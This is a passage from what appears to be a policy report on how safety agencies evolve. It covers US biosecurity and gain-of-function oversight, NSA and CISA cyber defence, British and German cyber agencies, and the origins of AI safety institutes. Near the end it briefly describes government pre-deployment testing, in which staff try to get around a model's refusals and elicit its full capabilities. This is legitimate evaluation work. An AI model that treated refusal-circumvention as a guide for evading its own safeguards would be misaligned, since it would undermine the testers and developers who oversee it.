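The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 in response to scientists' safety concerns rather than a foreign threat. A few months earlier, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976, and the committee advised on them.

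The NIH was paying for the research it oversaw, which was an obvious weakness. The guidelines bound only institutions that took its money, although many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered putting the rules into law, but many scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed.

The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. This was probably partly capture, because the regulated scientists had helped to write the rules and gained from relaxing them. It was probably also partly a response to evidence, because the accidents that Berg's group had feared did not happen, and a safety body should relax its rules when a hazard turns out to be smaller than it first seemed.

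The committee also took on reviewing human trials of gene therapy. The Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, was reviewing the same trials, and in 2019 the NIH ended the committee's case-by-case reviews and turned it into a panel on emerging technologies. The guidelines remained in force, but in August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, not just engineered DNA, while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

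So the committee lost its original role over about 45 years, although it had no rival and did not turn to promotion. It is a useful comparison for the bodies that Congress created or strengthened after 2001, which grew very quickly.

### What followed the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. According to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review from the NIH's infectious disease institute, the letters and the 11 September attacks "propelled the U.S. government to expand its biodefense research program".

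Congress also tightened biosecurity. A 1996 law, passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, had created a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. But the 1996 rules covered only transfers between laboratories, so a laboratory that already held anthrax and never sent it anywhere did not have to register. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reports that a 2001 law barred certain people, including those with criminal records, from receiving select agents, and that a 2002 law made laboratories register before possessing or using them. The 2002 law also required FBI checks on staff and gave the Department of Agriculture similar powers over threats to crops and livestock.

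These rules are backed by statute, and inspectors can arrive without notice. By April 2009 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the human health side of the programme, had referred 48 institutions for possible violations, and the health department's inspector general had fined 13 of them a total of $1,997,000, an average of about $154,000. However, the CDC also runs its own high-containment laboratories, and the rules don't cover laboratories that work only on pathogens outside the programme's list.

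Most of the new money went to biodefence. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax or smallpox vaccine, because the government might be the only buyer and might never buy. With the Project BioShield Act of 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to guarantee a market. The first large contract, worth $877 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen fell behind, and the government cancelled the deal in December 2006. The government had promised to pay on delivery, but VaxGen could not afford to get the vaccine to that stage.

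In the same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for the expensive stages in between. Its remit included natural outbreaks from the start. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA awarded $959 million for antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. A smallpox vaccine it had supported was available when mpox spread in 2022. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts 11 new products in the national stockpile under BioShield and more than $2 billion in contracts, but calls the programme's success a matter of "considerable debate".

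BARDA promotes an industry, but that industry makes products that protect people, so this does not count as a promotional mission in the relevant sense. The agency was also founded out of fear of attack, but came to cover more harms rather than fewer.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government set up in 2004, had the least power of the new bodies. It could only advise on "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that others could misuse. In December 2011 it asked two journals to leave out details of experiments on how bird flu spreads between mammals. Three months later, after seeing revised papers, it supported publication.

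*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls it remarkable that officials had flagged so few experiments, given the billions spent on the kind of work that might cause concern. Perhaps very little of the research was dangerous. But the paper notes that the new procedures did not specify how reviewers should weigh future benefits against future harms, and reviewers without a standard may approve most of what they see.

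### What the biodefence money paid for

American spending on civilian biodefence rose about eighteenfold in four years.

| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | In 2001 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.41 billion | $0.41 billion |
| 2005 (estimate) | $7.65 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2014 (proposed) | $6.69 billion | $5.0 billion |

The 2005 figure overstates the growth because it includes about $2.5 billion of BioShield money meant to last several years. Without that money, spending was still about twelve times the 2001 level. Spending then stayed high for a decade, as we would expect if a security threat protects a budget.

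It is hard to tell from the totals how much went to any one kind of protection. Sell and Watson (2013) found that only $835 million, or 12%, of the 2014 request was for biodefence alone. The rest was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as public health and hospital care. People can therefore cite the total to show that the country spends heavily on biodefence, or the smaller figure to argue for more money.

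The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for work to stop people from making or acquiring biological weapons, calculated that such work received less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding from 2001 to the 2008 budget. Companies, universities and members of Congress argue for spending on vaccines and laboratories, which may explain part of the imbalance.

### More laboratories and no single overseer

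The GAO's 2009 audit examined high-containment laboratories, which work at the top two of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for pathogens such as anthrax that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola. Seven level 4 laboratories were operating by June 2009, and the government expected to have 13 once the laboratories under way were finished. According to the GAO's figures, the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC rose much faster than the number of people working with select agents.

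| | 2004 | 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with registered level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | 61% |
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 228% |
| People approved to handle select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | 24% |

The middle row is not enough on its own, because an institution could count a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory, and the number of approved people is probably a better guide to the risk of theft. The figures also leave out every level 3 laboratory that did not handle select agents, and nobody knew how many of those there were.

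The GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none had the job of tracking all the high-containment laboratories. Many agencies had paid for construction based on their own views of what they needed, but nobody had assessed what the country needed or the laboratories' combined risk.

The total number of laboratories matters because a small risk at each can add up to a large one. If, for illustration, each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident that year across 415 laboratories would be 1 − 0.999⁴¹⁵, or about 34%. Across 1,362 laboratories, it would be about 74%. Inspectors could correctly report that each laboratory was very safe even though the combined risk was high.

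The audit also reviewed four well-known incidents, including a power failure at the CDC and a British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began at a laboratory site. It found that the causes included human error, failed equipment and poor maintenance. It recommended that the national security adviser name one body to evaluate the whole system. In 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC, the GAO reported that there was still no such body, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) said that no overarching federal law covered laboratory biosafety and biosecurity.

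Central oversight is possible. In Britain, a central body must approve new high-containment laboratories, as The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* pointed out when the 2009 audit appeared. The gap in American oversight looks like weak design, in Moe's sense, because each agency kept control of its own laboratories. The anthrax crisis made the gap worse because agencies got money to build laboratories before anyone had planned how to oversee them.

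### Whether defensive research creates the danger

In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at USAMRIID, the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, had sent the anthrax letters alone. He had died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later concluded that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a scientist in the biodefence programme carried out the attack that led to the biodefence boom. By August 2008 the government was building three new level 4 laboratories at Fort Detrick, including a replacement for USAMRIID's own.

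More defensive research means more people who know how to handle dangerous pathogens and more places from which those pathogens could escape. It can also alarm rival governments, because they cannot easily tell whether a closed laboratory is testing a vaccine or a weapon. After Biopreparat, American officials could hardly expect other governments to trust claims that their research was defensive.

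Defenders of the research reply that countermeasures depend on it. Nobody can be sure a vaccine works until it has been tested against the real pathogen. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax, so since 2002 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve such countermeasures on evidence from animals, and gathering that evidence requires containment laboratories. New diseases also emerge naturally, so closing the laboratories would remove one source of danger but leave people less prepared for another.

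This is a good argument for studying existing pathogens. It is weaker for "gain-of-function" research that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, because the experiment may create a threat that no enemy had and that might never have evolved. Supporters of that research say it can show which natural strains to watch and which vaccines might fail. The strength of their argument depends on how likely the dangerous version was to appear anyway, which nobody can reliably estimate.

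### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The US government had been trying to regulate gain-of-function research for more than ten years, through policies in 2012 and 2014, a funding pause that began in 2014, and a review framework in 2017. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the panel set up under the 2017 framework reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Funders such as the NIH decided which experiments the panel saw. The recombinant DNA committee had earlier faced the same problem, which had nothing to do with a foreign rival.

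The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the previous administration of approving research money for China and other countries where the United States could not expect proper biosafety. It told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home and to end funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China.

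The order required a new policy within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. It appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright, and it also:

- sends borderline projects to a single review body for the whole government;
- lets that body audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers reported no such risk;
- allows a ban of up to five years on federal life sciences money for breaking the rules;
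- bars funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern.

Most of this is plainly protective, and having a single reviewer fixes a fault in the earlier systems. But the "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its official name suggests. The funding agencies set it up and receive its recommendations, and the president's office must approve every plan for carrying out the policy. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would instead create a research security board by statute.

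The policy also leaves two large gaps. It mostly covers federally funded work, and stopping the rest would, according to the policy, take new legislation. It also does not prohibit research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group convened by the White House will monitor the use of AI in biology.

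Scientists disagreed about the resulting policy. Some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy covers work that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that experts think has a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome, and reasonable experts could differ on both. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had raised a similar concern about the original order, while welcoming parts of it, in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*.

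The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Research that might qualify remains suspended until the guidance and the review process are in place.

Rivalry with China explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Biden's policy was already moving toward stricter oversight, and many Republicans blamed the NIH for funding work in Wuhan that they suspected of causing the COVID-19 pandemic. Rivalry is most visible in the ban on research in countries of concern, which applies even to harmless projects. The ban has a safety reason, since American officials cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory. But it also ends collaborations that might have shown American scientists how safely those laboratories work.

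### Cancelled projects and missing staff

On 5 August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that BARDA would end 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of a virus. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in the announcement that the data showed they "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". The money would go to other kinds of vaccine.

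Kennedy's reason is weak. The COVID-19 vaccines of this type became much worse at preventing mild infections as new variants spread, but studies in many countries found that they still protected well against severe illness and death. Manufacturers can also redesign them quickly, which is especially valuable when the next pathogen is unknown.

A change of leadership explains the cancellations better than rivalry with China, which would be expected to increase spending on a technology that China is also developing. Kennedy had criticised vaccines for years, and he gained control of BARDA, which has wide discretion over what it funds. BARDA kept its mandate and its protective purpose but lost one of its most useful tools.

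The cuts to staff were broader. About 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post. Trump's officials cut the team, and at times nobody there worked on biosecurity full time. They also shut the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created, and reopened it only in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Trump had also ordered a revised policy, due in August 2025, on making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers, but it had not appeared a year later.

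This hollowing out happened while the government was announcing tougher rules. The White House said its commitment to biological safety was "clear and ongoing", and by August 2026 it was rebuilding some of this work because officials feared that AI could help people make pathogens. Fear of a new threat seems to bring back money and attention, but it is less clear that it brings back the experienced people who left.

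### Biotechnology as a race

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in its defence act for 2022, argued openly for promoting biotechnology. In April 2025 it reported that China was moving quickly toward dominance in the field and that the United States had only about three years to respond. It asked for at least $15 billion of public money over five years.

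The commission was never a safety body, so its report is not an example of conversion, but it shows how rivalry can create promotional institutions alongside protective ones. The effect depends on who wins the later arguments over money and rules. Some of the commission's language already appears in the safety documents. Trump's order on pathogen research also called for "driving global leadership in biotechnology", and the 2026 policy opens with the statement that life sciences research is necessary for such leadership. So far this language has not softened the bans, though officials could use it to justify exceptions. The policy already allows a faster review for research that is "critical to national security" if its potential benefits exceed its risks.

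### Britain's AI biosecurity initiative

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative and extra money for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) divides the £165 million into £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

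Most of this is biodefence, despite its name. The announcement allocates none of the £165 million to preventing laboratory accidents or screening people who buy synthetic DNA. Britain has other bodies that work on laboratory safety, so this need not be a failing, but a reader who saw only the headline figure could easily think the government was spending £165 million on keeping pathogens out of the wrong hands.

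The lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their AI models. The full amount would be twice the lab's public funding. The credits will probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because credits are usually valued at the prices customers pay rather than the cost of running the models.

There are good reasons to accept the credits, which will give the lab access to some of the best models available and let the government spend its own money on scientists and equipment. The conflict of interest is also milder than it would be at a regulator, since the lab's job is to find outbreaks, not to judge the companies. Even so, its researchers may be among the first to notice if a supplier's model makes biological attacks easier, and they would have to report a company whose help they need for their own work. Both companies providing the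 credits are also American, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

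## Computer security agencies, from 1981 to today

The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses the flaws it finds in computer systems, whereas biodefence laboratories are not supposed to use the pathogens they study. The NSA protects the government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries, and the same flaw can matter to both jobs. In this report, breaking into a rival's computers counts as a promotional mission because it is a military use of knowledge that defenders also need. The NSA has therefore had something close to a dual mandate since its founding in 1952.

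### Whether to report a flaw or keep it

Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in software that runs on hundreds of millions of computers. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer can fix it, which makes American hospitals and banks safer, but also the Russian defence ministry, and the NSA loses a way to spy. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can go on spying, but everyone who uses the software stays exposed, and a criminal or a rival may find the same flaw.

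The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017, after critics alleged that attackers had exploited flaws the government had kept to itself, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017), by a privacy group, also describes the rules. In outline:

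1. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat asks other agencies with an interest whether they would disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. If they disagree, a review board decides. Its members include the CIA and the NSA, but also the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days when possible.
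5. The board periodically reconsiders the flaws that the government has kept.

An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. That is probably true, but outsiders can't tell how often it happens. The first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws but gave no figure for those kept secret, so it doesn't show whether the government discloses most of the flaws it finds. The policy also exempts some flaws covered by agreements with contractors or foreign governments, and it is not written into law.

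The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else finds it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, estimated 15% to 20%. The chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% at the RAND rate (1 − 0.943⁵) and about 56% at 15% a year. An agency that believes the RAND estimate can reasonably keep more flaws secret than one that believes the higher estimate. AI tools that search code for flaws should raise the rate, which strengthens the case for reporting them.

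Thieves can also steal the flaws that an agency keeps secret. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its hacking tools. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean exploited the flaw with a stolen NSA tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The hospitals could have installed the fix in the two months before the attack, but they might have had about five years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw earlier.

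### The NSA's defensive side

In 1981 the Defense Department set up a computer security centre at the NSA, mainly to judge whether commercial computers were safe enough for military secrets. In a 1984 directive, NSDD-145, President Reagan cited the threat of foreign interception and put the NSA in charge of protecting government computers that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. Two years later the national security adviser, John Poindexter, stretched "sensitive" to cover economic and other civilian information, and officials began visiting commercial database companies to ask about their customers.

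Many in Congress did not want the NSA, a military spy agency, deciding who could see unclassified information. A first bill failed in 1985, according to the encyclopedia entry *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The 1987 act passed and gave responsibility for civilian systems to the standards agency that is now NIST, which later hosted the US AI institute. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* notes that the act limited the NSA to technical assistance in civilian work. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and certain military ones, according to a NIST bulletin.

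Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the 1984 directive fairly well, since a claim about a foreign threat brought the NSA new powers over civilians. It doesn't explain the 1987 act, because the Cold War was still going on and the objections were about privacy and civilian control. The House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* includes the bill's declaration that improving the "security and privacy" of sensitive federal information was in the public interest.

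The separation was weaker in practice than in law, because most of the government's cryptographers still worked at the NSA. A 1989 agreement created a joint working group with three members from NIST and three from the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of the methods came from the NSA, and a year later two Microsoft researchers showed that its designer could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method.

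This is the best evidence that the NSA's offensive mission damaged protection. If the allegation is right, the NSA put a weakness into a standard meant to protect Americans, which goes further than keeping quiet about one. Moving a protective duty to another agency had not helped much while that agency depended on the NSA for expertise.

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive directorate a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged the directorate with its much larger spying directorate. NSA leaders argued that attackers and defenders need the same skills and should share what they learn. In the two-task model, this would make the tasks complementary. Critics replied that companies would be less willing to report security problems to people who might exploit them.

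In October 2019 the NSA created a separate Cybersecurity Directorate, which it said would reinvigorate its defensive mission, implying that the mission had weakened somewhat. Three months later the agency publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. This single disclosure shows that the NSA sometimes gives up a valuable flaw, but not how often. Relations with Russia and China were worsening before both reorganisations, yet the two went in opposite directions, so rivalry alone cannot have determined how the NSA organised its defensive work.

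### From a protection directorate to CISA

The main civilian defender is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It began in 2007 as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a DHS office that looked after federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power plants.

Russia's interference in the 2016 election was its founding crisis as a separate agency. In January 2017 DHS designated election systems as critical infrastructure. State officials from both parties protested that the department had no authority over elections and asked the new Trump administration to reverse the decision. The administration kept the designation, and the states gradually came to value the money, intelligence and technical help that came with it (Votebeat, 2026). In November 2018, with very little opposition, Congress renamed the directorate and established the new agency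 in law.

CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies about their own networks. It works with companies and states mostly through advice, free tests and warnings, so it depends on their trust.

The table gives CISA's annual budget and the number of people on its payroll. Staff figures and recent budgets come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Earlier budgets come from the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing DHS Component Funding* (2021) and *Comparing DHS Component Funding, FY2024* (2024), and from Painter's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2022), except the 2020 figure, which was calculated by subtraction from a larger total. Prices are based on an assumed inflation rate of 3% in 2026.

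| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2025 prices | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (as the directorate) | $1.91 billion | $2.45 billion | 3,497 |
| 2019 | $1.68 billion | $2.12 billion | 3,291 |
| 2020 | $2.02 billion | $2.51 billion | 2,102 |
| 2021 | $2.02 billion | $2.41 billion | 2,392 |
| 2022 | $2.59 billion | $2.85 billion | 2,671 |
| 2023 | $2.91 billion | $3.07 billion | 3,155 |
| 2024 | $2.87 billion | $2.95 billion | 3,395 |
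| 2025 | $2.87 billion | $2.87 billion | 3,178 |
| 2026 | $2.61 billion | $2.53 billion | 2,285 (March) |

Two of the declines are misleading. The budget fell in 2019 because the office that manages biometric records such as fingerprints moved elsewhere in DHS, and staff numbers fell in 2020 because the guards who protect federal buildings also moved to another part of the department. The figures also leave out a one-time $650 million that Congress added in 2021 after Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies.

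Between 2020 and 2024, CISA's staff grew by 62%, much as we would expect if a foreign threat protects a safety body. By March 2026, the agency had lost a third of its staff. Its budget fell less, but after inflation it was 18% below its 2023 peak and about the same as in 2020.

### The cuts since 2025

The cuts began with staff who worked on elections. In February 2025 DHS put on leave the staff who dealt with foreign disinformation, along with a team of 10 regional election security advisers, according to NPR (2025). In March it cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them for election officials (OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025)). Layoffs and offers of paid resignation then reduced staff across the agency. Many people who accepted the offers stayed on the payroll until the end of September, which probably explains why the official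 staff count fell most sharply after that.

The Trump administration gave its reasons in its 2027 budget request. In *Department of Homeland Security*, the White House promised to return CISA to its "core mission" of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. It accused the agency of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems" and complained of waste, duplication and self-promotion.

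The censorship charge has some basis. During the 2020 election, CISA staff forwarded reports of false claims about voting to social media companies, which decided whether to remove the posts. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court threw out the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not rule on the First Amendment question. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, told the Associated Press that the agency "does not censor, has never censored" (*US cybersecurity agency's future role in elections remains murky*). People can reasonably object to a security agency passing on complaints about lawful speech, even if it leaves the decision to the company.

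But few people did this work, and the cuts went much further. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 2027 request would end CISA's work on the security of chemical plants, shrink its national force of security advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators. AFCEA, a trade association, said the request would also end funding for bombing prevention. Protecting chemical plants and supporting infrastructure operators are part of the core mission that the White House said it wanted to restore.

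The size of the proposed cut to CISA's 2027 budget depends on the comparison. The White House called it $707 million. It is $386 million against the 2025 budget and $118 million against the 2026 budget, which Congress passed 27 days after the request came out. The request is $109 million more than the president's 2026 request. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* suggested that officials had used different starting points because the 2026 budget was still unsettled.

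The proposed job cuts would mostly remove empty posts. The request would eliminate 867 positions at CISA, leaving 2,865, but the agency had only 2,285 people in March, so it could hire 580 and still fit within the request. Although people in the programmes due to close could lose their jobs, the overall reduction would not by itself require the 900 more layoffs that Clark and Mannix (2026) reported as possible in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

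By then DHS had begun to rebuild the agency. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans for about 300 new hires, and by September 2026 about 250 people were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 25% fewer staff than in 2024. In October, CISA published a strategy that gives it a year to review its services and focus more on threats to infrastructure (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

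### Why CISA shrank

CISA has lost much of its capacity, but there is little sign that it has taken on a different mission, such as selling American software or helping the NSA break into foreign networks.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for this. Chinese hackers had recently got into American telecoms companies and infrastructure, so a government that cared only about beating China would have had good reason to strengthen its civilian defences. In August 2026 federal agencies warned of a further threat from attackers who were using AI to write code that exploited flaws in infrastructure (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Former officials and industry leaders feared that CISA no longer had the capacity to help utilities and banks prepare (Axios, 2026, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*).

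Domestic political conflict fits the timing much better. Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicised a statement by election officials that the election had been the most secure in American history. ProPublica reported that the agency had also supplied research disproving many claims of vote hacking. In 2023, House Republicans sought to cut CISA's budget by 25%, but MeriTalk reported that the final reduction was only $34 million. The suspensions began within weeks of Trump's return to office in January 2025, and in April he ordered a federal investigation of Krebs.

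CISA's losses seem to be more than its share of Trump's government-wide cuts, since total DHS staff hardly changed between September 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, CISA shrank by 33%, more than any other large part of the department, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by 46%. The smaller office that guards against weapons of mass destruction lost even more, 39%, though it had no dispute with the president over elections. So some of CISA's losses probably reflect a general shift toward immigration enforcement, much as the Coast Guard's safety work lost out to port security after 2001.

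The foreign threat gave CISA some protection in Congress. Its 2026 budget was $227 million above the president's request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and restored money for a centre that shares information about threats to elections. Republicans also backed $20 million for critical posts, which the House Appropriations Committee justified as a way "to counter the threat from China". But Congress can fund posts without ensuring that the executive fills them well. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and went through the longest funding lapse in its parent department's history, from 14 February to 30 April 2026.

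Trust may be harder to rebuild than staff numbers. NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) described local officials who now worried about interference from DHS. They fear that the government will use CISA for partisan purposes. That would be a more serious change than losing staff, though it still wouldn't be promotion of a technology. If states stopped sharing information with CISA, the agency would be weaker even if Congress restored its whole budget.

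### Britain's and Germany's designs

Britain's civilian cyber defence body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks into foreign systems. A 1994 law gives GCHQ both defensive and intelligence duties. Germany separated the two duties. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a civilian agency under the interior ministry in 1991.

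The British design gives defenders quick access to secrets. If GCHQ learns from a foreign network that hackers are preparing to attack a British water company, NCSC staff can see the intelligence, remove anything that would expose its source and warn the company. A small country may also have too few top specialists to staff two agencies well.

Spies might overrule defenders when both work in the same agency. Under the rules GCHQ published in 2018, the default is to disclose flaws, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that settles the hardest cases. In the US process, by contrast, the NSA runs the secretariat. In May 2019 the NCSC reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft that could have let an attack spread from computer to computer, as WannaCry had. The flaw would have been very valuable to spies, so defenders inside an intelligence agency can evidently win at least some disputes over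 disclosure.

Germany's separation is only partial. The interior ministry oversees the BSI as well as the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, and in 2017 it set up an agency to help the police and the intelligence service get around encryption. Separating the agencies therefore moved the conflict up to the minister, just as it moved up to the commerce secretary when the US Commerce Department kept export control and trade promotion in separate agencies. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make all state bodies report security flaws to the BSI, but it collapsed in 2024 without passing such a law.

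The BSI has stronger legal powers than its British counterpart, the NCSC, which mostly advises. Under a law that took effect in December 2025, the BSI supervises about 29,500 companies and can fine them or order them to fix problems. A regulator inside an intelligence agency would make many companies uneasy, since an inspection would give the agency a reason to look at their systems.

No good evidence shows which design protects people better. Britain scored 99.5 out of 100 and Germany 97.4 on the International Telecommunication Union's 2020 cybersecurity index, which counts laws, strategies and institutions rather than successful attacks. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from more than 5% in mid-2016 to about 3% in late 2017, after the NCSC began asking hosting companies to remove them. This is a real improvement, but an agency outside GCHQ could have sent the same requests.

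Incident counts don't settle the question either. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 a year earlier, but the increase could come from more attacks, weaker defences or better detection. German officials also use different categories. A useful comparison would require knowing how many flaws each country's spies found, how many they reported and how quickly, and both governments keep most of that secret.

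How close a security agency should be to intelligence services may depend on its task. Closeness helps when warning companies about foreign hackers, but an agency that writes encryption standards is better off at a distance, because users have to believe that nobody left a weakness in on purpose, and the NSA's random number generator gave them a reason to doubt that.

Neither position guarantees an agency's leaders protection from politics. In October 2022 Germany's interior minister removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a television satirist accused him of links to Russian intelligence. A later inquiry found no wrongdoing. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, despite that agency's closeness to secret work.

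## How AI safety institutes arose, and what became of those outside the US and UK

Most AI safety institutes rely on voluntary cooperation, as CAISI does in the United States. They cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release, whereas CISA can give orders to federal agencies and Germany's BSI can fine companies.

The British institute was the first, and other governments copied much of its design. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for it: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safer, and sharing what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. Some institutes also write guidance. Japan's has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), according to a briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office.

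A typical pre-deployment test starts when a developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Staff set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure, and try to get around its refusals. They also use better prompts and tools to find the most it can do, because weak testing could make a dangerous model look harmless. The institute then sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

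British ministers wrote that their institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that forcing companies to share models would take new legislation. Relying on goodwill also carries a risk that is hard to see from outside. Wählisch (2026) argued in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could lose access to that company's next model. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

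The main exception is the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether the founders feared rivals

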